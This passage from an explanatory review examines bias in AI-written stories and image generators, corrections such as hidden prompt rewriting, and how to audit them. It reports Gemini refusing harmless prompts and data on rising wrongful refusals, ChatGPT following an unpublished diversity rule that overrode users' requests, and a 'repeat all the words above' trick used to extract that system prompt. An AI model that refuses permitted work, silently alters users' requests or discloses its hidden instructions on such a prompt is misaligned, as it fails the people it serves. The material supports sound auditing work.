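Finkley and colleagues want developers to spread genders more evenly instead of avoiding them. One could reasonably defend OLMo's stories by arguing that a bear called "it" leaves every child free to imagine a girl or a boy, and that a neutral bear is better than another male one. This defence doesn't apply to GPT-5.1's stories, where two thirds of the animals were male. The neutral stories did little for nonbinary representation, since only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single animal.

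### Changing the child, the character or the user

Muthukumarana and colleagues asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100–200 words. The prompts differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son, the family's country of origin, and who was telling the story. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they searched the remaining 62,873 stories for words from published lists and counted them, including words for agency (achieving and leading) and communion (caring and belonging).

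After adjusting for model, country and storyteller, agency words were 8.5% more frequent in the sons' stories than in the daughters', and communion words were 6.7% less frequent. In 150 words, a son would hear about 5.2 agency words on average and a daughter about 4.8, a difference too small for a parent to notice in one story. But the balance shifted toward agency words in the sons' stories for all 15 models with enough usable stories.

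The word counts include every character, so a brave grandmother raises the agency score of a story for a son. Some of the word lists also fit bedtime stories badly. The career list matched only 320 words in the whole collection, too few to compare most models. Three people rated 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings agreed with the word counts more closely for some qualities than for others.

Two South African education researchers, Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma, sent 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot in 2026 and described the results in Daily Maverick, a South African news site. They varied the main character's name, using 12 names that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. They also used two story openings, one in which the character got out of bed and another in which the character collected a school-leaving certificate and looked forward to telling the family.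 McKenna and Tshuma report that male characters usually made plans, while female characters had feelings and obligations to others. They also report that the fathers of Black characters were often dead or absent.

The article gives examples but no counts or rules for classifying the stories, so readers can't tell how strong the pattern was. Twelve names, two openings and four chatbots make 96 combinations. The other 16 prompts may have used the researchers' own two names, which would mean only one story per combination. The second opening also calls the character "he" or "she" and introduces a family scene, so the name isn't the only cue. The article's most striking contrast is between ChatGPT's Schalk, who plans an engineering career, and Grok's Nompilo, who feels "a familiar weight in her chest", but these stories differ in the character's gender, the name's ethnic association and the chatbot.

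In one example, ChatGPT placed a character called Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment, but when the real McKenna was logged in, it made the character a South African researcher drinking rooibos tea. An audit run from a personal account may therefore reflect the account's history as well as the model.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took about 1.1 million real first messages to ChatGPT and generated new answers as if the users had different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often through its memory feature. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers, then subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that matched it, as in the bear example.

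In one study, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes in a random sample of chats was below 0.1% for each of the six models tested. Of the 66 tasks identified, "write a story" had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1% for the others. The researchers also tested four models before their final reinforcement learning, a stage of tuning that rewards preferred answers. The finished versions had roughly 3 to 12 times less gender bias.

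The judge also listed smaller differences in stories from GPT-4o mini. Users with female-sounding names more often got stories with a female main character and more emotion, while users with male-sounding names got stories with a slightly darker tone. When the judge compared pairs of stories to decide which used more female pronouns for the main character, it chose the female-named user's story 52.7% of the time and the male-named user's story 47.3% of the time.

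These results don't conflict with the animal study, because OpenAI's measure detects only differences between stories written for users with different names. A chatbot that gave Mary and John the same male hero would get a perfect score. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that real groups of users differ in what they ask and how they write, which changing a name can't capture. Outsiders can apply the method to other chatbots but can't reproduce the results exactly, because the messages are private.

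### Words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced the word-comparison method for language models in *Marked Personas*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that distinguished each group from a default (White for race, male for gender). To count as typical of Black women, for example, a word had to stand out against descriptions of both White people and men. Their score is a more elaborate version of the one above that also uses word counts from the other descriptions to keep rare words from looking important.

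The words that distinguished Asian women included "petite" and "almond-shaped," while those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience." Hardly any of the distinguishing words were negative, so a filter for insults would miss them. Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still be harmful. If Black women in fiction are defined by resilience, hardship starts to look like a normal part of their lives.

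The comparison also showed patterns that a fixed list would miss. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people scored higher than its descriptions of Black people on a published list of stereotypes about Black people, which includes "tall" and "athletic". An auditor who used only that list might have concluded that GPT-3.5 did not stereotype Black people.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on stories, generating 30 for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. Apart from words that named the group, only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" stood out in stories about the default groups. "Martial arts" stood out in stories about Asian people, and words such as "determined" stood out in stories about other non-default groups, especially women of colour. Because every prompt named the group, the results show how these models wrote about a requested group, not whom they wrote about by default.

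A word comparison can't detect what all the groups share. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Palestinian and Israeli ones had olive trees, which a word comparison would find easily. But by reading the stories, the researchers found that most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival.

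The fjords in the Norwegian stories are fairly weak evidence of stereotyping, since "a Norwegian story" almost has to include some sign of Norway. The shared plot is more interesting, but it isn't clearly discriminatory, because American stories followed it too. If the plot is closer to American storytelling than to some other countries' own, as Rettberg and Wigers suspect, it would serve those countries worse.

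*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites an earlier study in which stories about non-Western children had traditional themes more often than modern ones. That work was mostly in English. The *BIASEDTALES-ML* dataset combines eight languages with different cultural settings, so researchers can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the culture named in the prompt.

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) examined social media posts, rather than fiction, that models wrote from the perspective of disabled people. The models idealised disabled people's lives and played down the difficulties. As with the resilient Black women, counting negative words would miss the problem.

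### How reliable are model judges?

A model can rate thousands of stories in the time a person needs to read a few, but its ratings may differ from people's. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the average ratings of paid workers and found correlations of 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. OpenAI's results are therefore much more trustworthy for gender than for Hispanic users.

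When judging stories with Hispanic names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, twice GPT-4o's. The researchers' statement that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o therefore holds for gender but not for Hispanic names. An auditor could use different judges for different groups, after checking each against human ratings.

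The information given to the judge model also affects its verdicts. When Eloundou and colleagues initially told GPT-4o which group had received each answer, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so even after they swapped the groups, which contradicted its first verdict. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and having the judge infer which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

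Even a simple-sounding question about a story, such as who the main character is, can be hard to answer. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people and two model judges labelled 100 generated narratives. The models matched the human majority 82% and 86% of the time on which character had higher status, but only about 70% of the time on who the main character was. The people also agreed with each other slightly less on the main character, so some of the narratives may not have had a clear one.

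Other checks of model judges have been more encouraging. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a model judge rated 150 responses, including longer texts, and agreed with two of the researchers almost as well as the two agreed with each other. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that a judge's scores rose and fell with people's, but people used a narrower range. Such a judge can help rank models, but an auditor shouldn't treat its score as the amount of bias a person would see.

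Human checks can also make a judge look better than it is. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 79% of the time. The raters then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with it, this time seeing its label and reasons. Agreement rose to 97% after counting the labels they now found acceptable. Some raters may have noticed something they had missed, and others may have deferred to a confident explanation. The researchers rightly warn against treating the 97% as an independent measure of agreement. To measure agreement independently, people have to label the stories before they see the judge's answer.

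## Corrections that caused new failures

A developer who finds that a generator draws doctors mostly as men can retrain it, but that takes time and money. It is much quicker to leave the generator unchanged and alter the software around it. The software can add words for ethnicity or gender to a prompt, so that "a doctor" becomes "a South Asian female doctor". Where a chat model passes requests to the generator, as in ChatGPT, the developer can instruct the chat model to add these details. The developer can also block requests that seem likely to produce an offensive picture. Any of these measures can spoil requests that used to work.

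### Adding diversity to the prompt

An early example is OpenAI's July 2022 announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The company had begun to adjust the output whenever a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. It also didn't give the two rates behind "12 times", so the share could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 0.5% to 6%. The announcement includes no results for prompts where added diversity would be a mistake.

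In 2023, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3 so that it described people more diversely when it rewrote a vague prompt. On a test of how well the rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines, this raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Using a second language model to revise the rewritten prompts raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly because of the delay it added.

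OpenAI also published examples of rewriting that went wrong. A scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young White woman with freckles. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed the background as well as the man. In a picture of two musicians, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although calling him African had no such effect.

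In December 2023, Derek Leben got ChatGPT to repeat its hidden instructions by asking for "all the words above". Conitzer and Leben write on an Oxford University AI ethics site that one rule required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender and to use all descents "with EQUAL probability". The six examples included both "Caucasian" and "White" but nothing for East Asian people. If ChatGPT had used only those six equally, a third of the people would have been White and none East Asian. Chatbots can misquote their own instructions, so the exact wording is uncertain. A month later the rule was gone, and Conitzer and Leben could find no explanation from OpenAI.

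### Why neutral prompts miss the damage

A neutral prompt, such as a request for a picture of a doctor, doesn't specify a demographic group, so a picture of any kind of person is correct. If a product adds demographic terms to such prompts, its output will usually look more diverse and never look mistaken.

Suppose a product draws a varied set of people for 20 of 100 neutral prompts and gets 98 of 100 requests for specific people right, such as "the Founding Fathers" or "a Black teacher". The developer then adds a word for a random demographic group to every request. The product now draws a varied set for 95 of the neutral prompts but gets only 60 of the specific requests right. An auditor who tests only neutral prompts will report a large improvement and miss 38 new failures.

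Automatically rewriting a user's prompt can spoil a precise request even when the rewrite has nothing to do with diversity. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chat app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, the app had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it apparently refused to draw White people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and published an explanation the next day.

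The explanation came from a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google's aim was that someone who asked for football players, or a person walking a dog, would see a range of people. Someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have received exactly that. Raghavan gave two causes for the failure:

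- Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew but hadn't allowed for requests where variety would be wrong.
- Over time, the model became more cautious than Google intended. It misread harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them.

A test made up of prompts like "someone walking a dog" would have missed the first problem, and most of the second if the auditor counted only finished pictures.

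Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but he gave no list of failed prompts and no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how common either problem was. He also didn't say whether the "tuning" rewrote prompts or changed the model itself, so the case is weaker evidence about prompt rewriting than people often assume.

### Measuring historical accuracy

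The Gemini pictures prompted researchers to measure how much such corrections reduced accuracy. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 cases, each a group of participants in a historical event. They had GPT-4o use Wikipedia to label which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

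The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a phrase calling for diversity. One score for race is the percentage of seven categories correctly present or absent in each picture. DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% with the plain prompt and about 56.5% with either diversity phrase, a difference of roughly half a category per picture. Stable Diffusion fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one phrase and 58.6% with the other.

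The plain prompts scored badly too, and labelling errors may explain part of that. If FairFace mislabels one White face in a crowd as Latino, the picture counts as showing a group that wasn't there. In about 36% of the race cases where diversity increased, accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because the real participants were more mixed than the generator's default.

The paper's most prominent figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, deserves less trust. It equals the average for DALL·E 3 alone, and most of it comes from the gender results. One row of those results matches a row for Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

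Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the prompt. This raised DALL·E 3's race score to about 69%, above its score with no diversity phrase. However, the model searched Wikipedia the same way the researchers did to make the answer key, so the remedy might do less well on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

OpenAI published its own test of "ahistorical and unrealistic bias" in March 2025. Its two sample prompts are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3 generated people with the expected attributes 92% of the time, compared with 97% for 4o image generation. OpenAI considers the test essentially solved.

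OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts its test used, list them all, or explain how it counted refusals. It chose only cases where everyone should belong to the same group, so a generator that made every historical crowd uniform would do well, even if it left colonial troops out of pictures of the First World War. The score also excludes requests that name a group, so it doesn't measure whether a prompt like "a white veterinarian" works.

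A generator that never varies the people it draws could pass this test, which is the opposite weakness to that of a test of neutral prompts. OpenAI published both demographic figures and historical test results for 4o, but omitted them from its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5.

### Asking five generators to be fair

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, gave five generators neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office", then added an instruction to be diverse. They made ten pictures per prompt for each of five occupations, about 500 in all, and at least two people reviewed each picture. These are some of the results:

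| Generator and occupation | Women, neutral | Women, with instruction | White, neutral | White, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 70% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 100% | 100% | 90% | 83% |

The instruction often replaced one uniform set of people with another. Across all 25 combinations of generator and occupation, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split barely changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. The number of combinations with no White people rose from 5 to 11.

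Each result is based on only ten pictures, so single results are unreliable, and the race figures leave out everyone who wasn't labelled Asian, Black or White. The overall pattern is more convincing, and it suggests that asking for diversity in general terms gives users little control over the result. Corrections can have side effects in text too. Finkley and colleagues suspect that steering models towards neutral language helped to remove female characters from animal stories.

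### Unequal refusal

A product can also avoid offensive pictures by refusing requests, but this may deny some groups a service that others receive. OpenAI tested 4o image generation on prompts based on outside testers' attempts to break the rules. Adding a layer of refusals by the chat model cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

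Even a wrongful refusal rate of 0.7% could hide a serious problem for a small group. If 1% of permitted requests named disabled people and all the wrongful refusals were among those requests, 70% of them would fail. OpenAI doesn't break the scores down by group, so readers can't rule this out.

Evidence about requests that name disabled or LGBTQ+ people is mostly anecdotal. Smith and colleagues describe a single incident, a refused photo of a person with bipolar disorder. The audit that counted Nano Banana 2's refusals used prompts that named no group, so it can't show whether naming one makes a refusal more likely. There is some reason to suspect that it does, because word filters for training data removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, and OpenAI also used word lists, along with text classifiers, to block DALL·E 3 prompts.

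Developers can make refusals less crude by having the model take context into account. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour (writing as reservoirsamples), describes a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. For example, 4o's rules allow hateful symbols in educational or critical pictures. Refusals may still be unequal, because a model that uses context can also apply stricter standards to some groups.

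### Three views of hidden diversity

Some critics consider these corrections dishonest. After the Gemini pictures, they said Google's culture had a "pro-diversity bias", according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Popular AI recounts a more ordinary complaint from a developer who asked for a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities. The charge is strong when a request has a factual answer or when the product overrides what the user wrote. It is much weaker for a prompt like "a doctor", because the generator's unadjusted choice is no more truthful than the adjusted one.

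Others object that rewriting hides bias without changing the model. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) tested ChatGPT by requesting images of people in 11 occupations, then repeating each request with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Nine of the first 11 people were White and seven were men. Most of the second set were women with short dark hair and no obvious race, but the apparent ages barely changed, so the people in senior jobs were still older. The article reports 11 women in the second set but describes the line cook as a man, so there were at most ten.

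This is an illustration rather than an audit because it has only one picture per prompt. It also doesn't test ChatGPT's own rewriting, since the user typed the instruction. There is more direct evidence from after ChatGPT's diversity rule disappeared, when Conitzer and Leben report "obvious effects" on the pictures, although they show only two examples. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) ask whether prompt engineering can be enough or whether developers will have to deal with the training data.

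Defenders see rewriting prompts as an imperfect improvement. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor benefits from a better picture even if the model hasn't changed. Conitzer and Leben add that the public can criticize instructions written in plain English in a way it can't criticize a model's weights. This is a good argument for publishing the instructions, but OpenAI hadn't published the diversity rule, and Leben needed a trick to read it.

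### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government sided with the first group of critics. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and "another" that refused to make pictures celebrating White people's achievements but made them for other races. The order gives no source or count for either claim. A Fox Business headline attributes a similar refusal to Gemini, so both examples may concern the same product.

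The order applies to what federal agencies buy, not to what companies sell to the public. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and admits uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

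The order sets no standard for who should appear in a picture. It also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A diversity rule that users can read might therefore be acceptable, but the hidden rule that Leben found probably wouldn't be.

The order covers models that write text, although its main examples are pictures. The White House budget office (OMB) extended it slightly in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies to apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable". Language model vendors must supply basic documents and a way to report violations. Agencies can also ask for bias test results, including those from tests that compare pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for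 its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order is still in force, and agencies have spent 2026 adding its requirements to their purchasing rules. OMB gave them until 11 March to update their policies. In May, the Department of Energy issued mandatory procedures under the same title (2026). The Pentagon followed with guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

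The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has its own rules for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies disputed points in a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA then changed some of the language at the industry's request, and the rules took effect on 19 October, as Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

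### Testing for both errors

To catch a narrow default and a bad correction in the same audit, an auditor can pair each neutral prompt with similar requests that have a right answer:

| Request | Example | Correct result | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | "a teacher" | A range of people | A narrow default |
| Group named | "a Black teacher", "a White teacher" | The person requested, equally often | Ignored requests and unequal refusal |
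| Uniform historical group | "the Founding Fathers" | The group that was there | Added diversity |
| Mixed historical group | "Allied soldiers in the First World War" | Several groups across the set | Erased diversity |
| No people | "a kingdom of potatoes" | No people | Unwanted additions |

The auditor should run the whole set before and after a correction, through the same product that users see, and save any rewritten prompts. Each row should be scored separately, because an average can hide new failures. In the invented example above, the average of the two scores rises from 59 to 77.5 even though the product now fails 40 of the 100 requests that have a right answer.

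Auditors should count refusals separately. If a product refuses half of the requests for "a gay couple at their wedding" and draws the rest well, an auditor who looks only at finished pictures will give it a perfect score. The auditor should send the same request with "a straight couple" and compare the refusal rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 requests for each couple. They should also check whether the product has removed the word "gay" without telling the user, because the user then gets a picture but not the one they asked for.

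Rare historical errors also take a large sample to find. If none of 300 requests fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. A product that generates a million historical pictures a day could still get up to 10,000 of them wrong.
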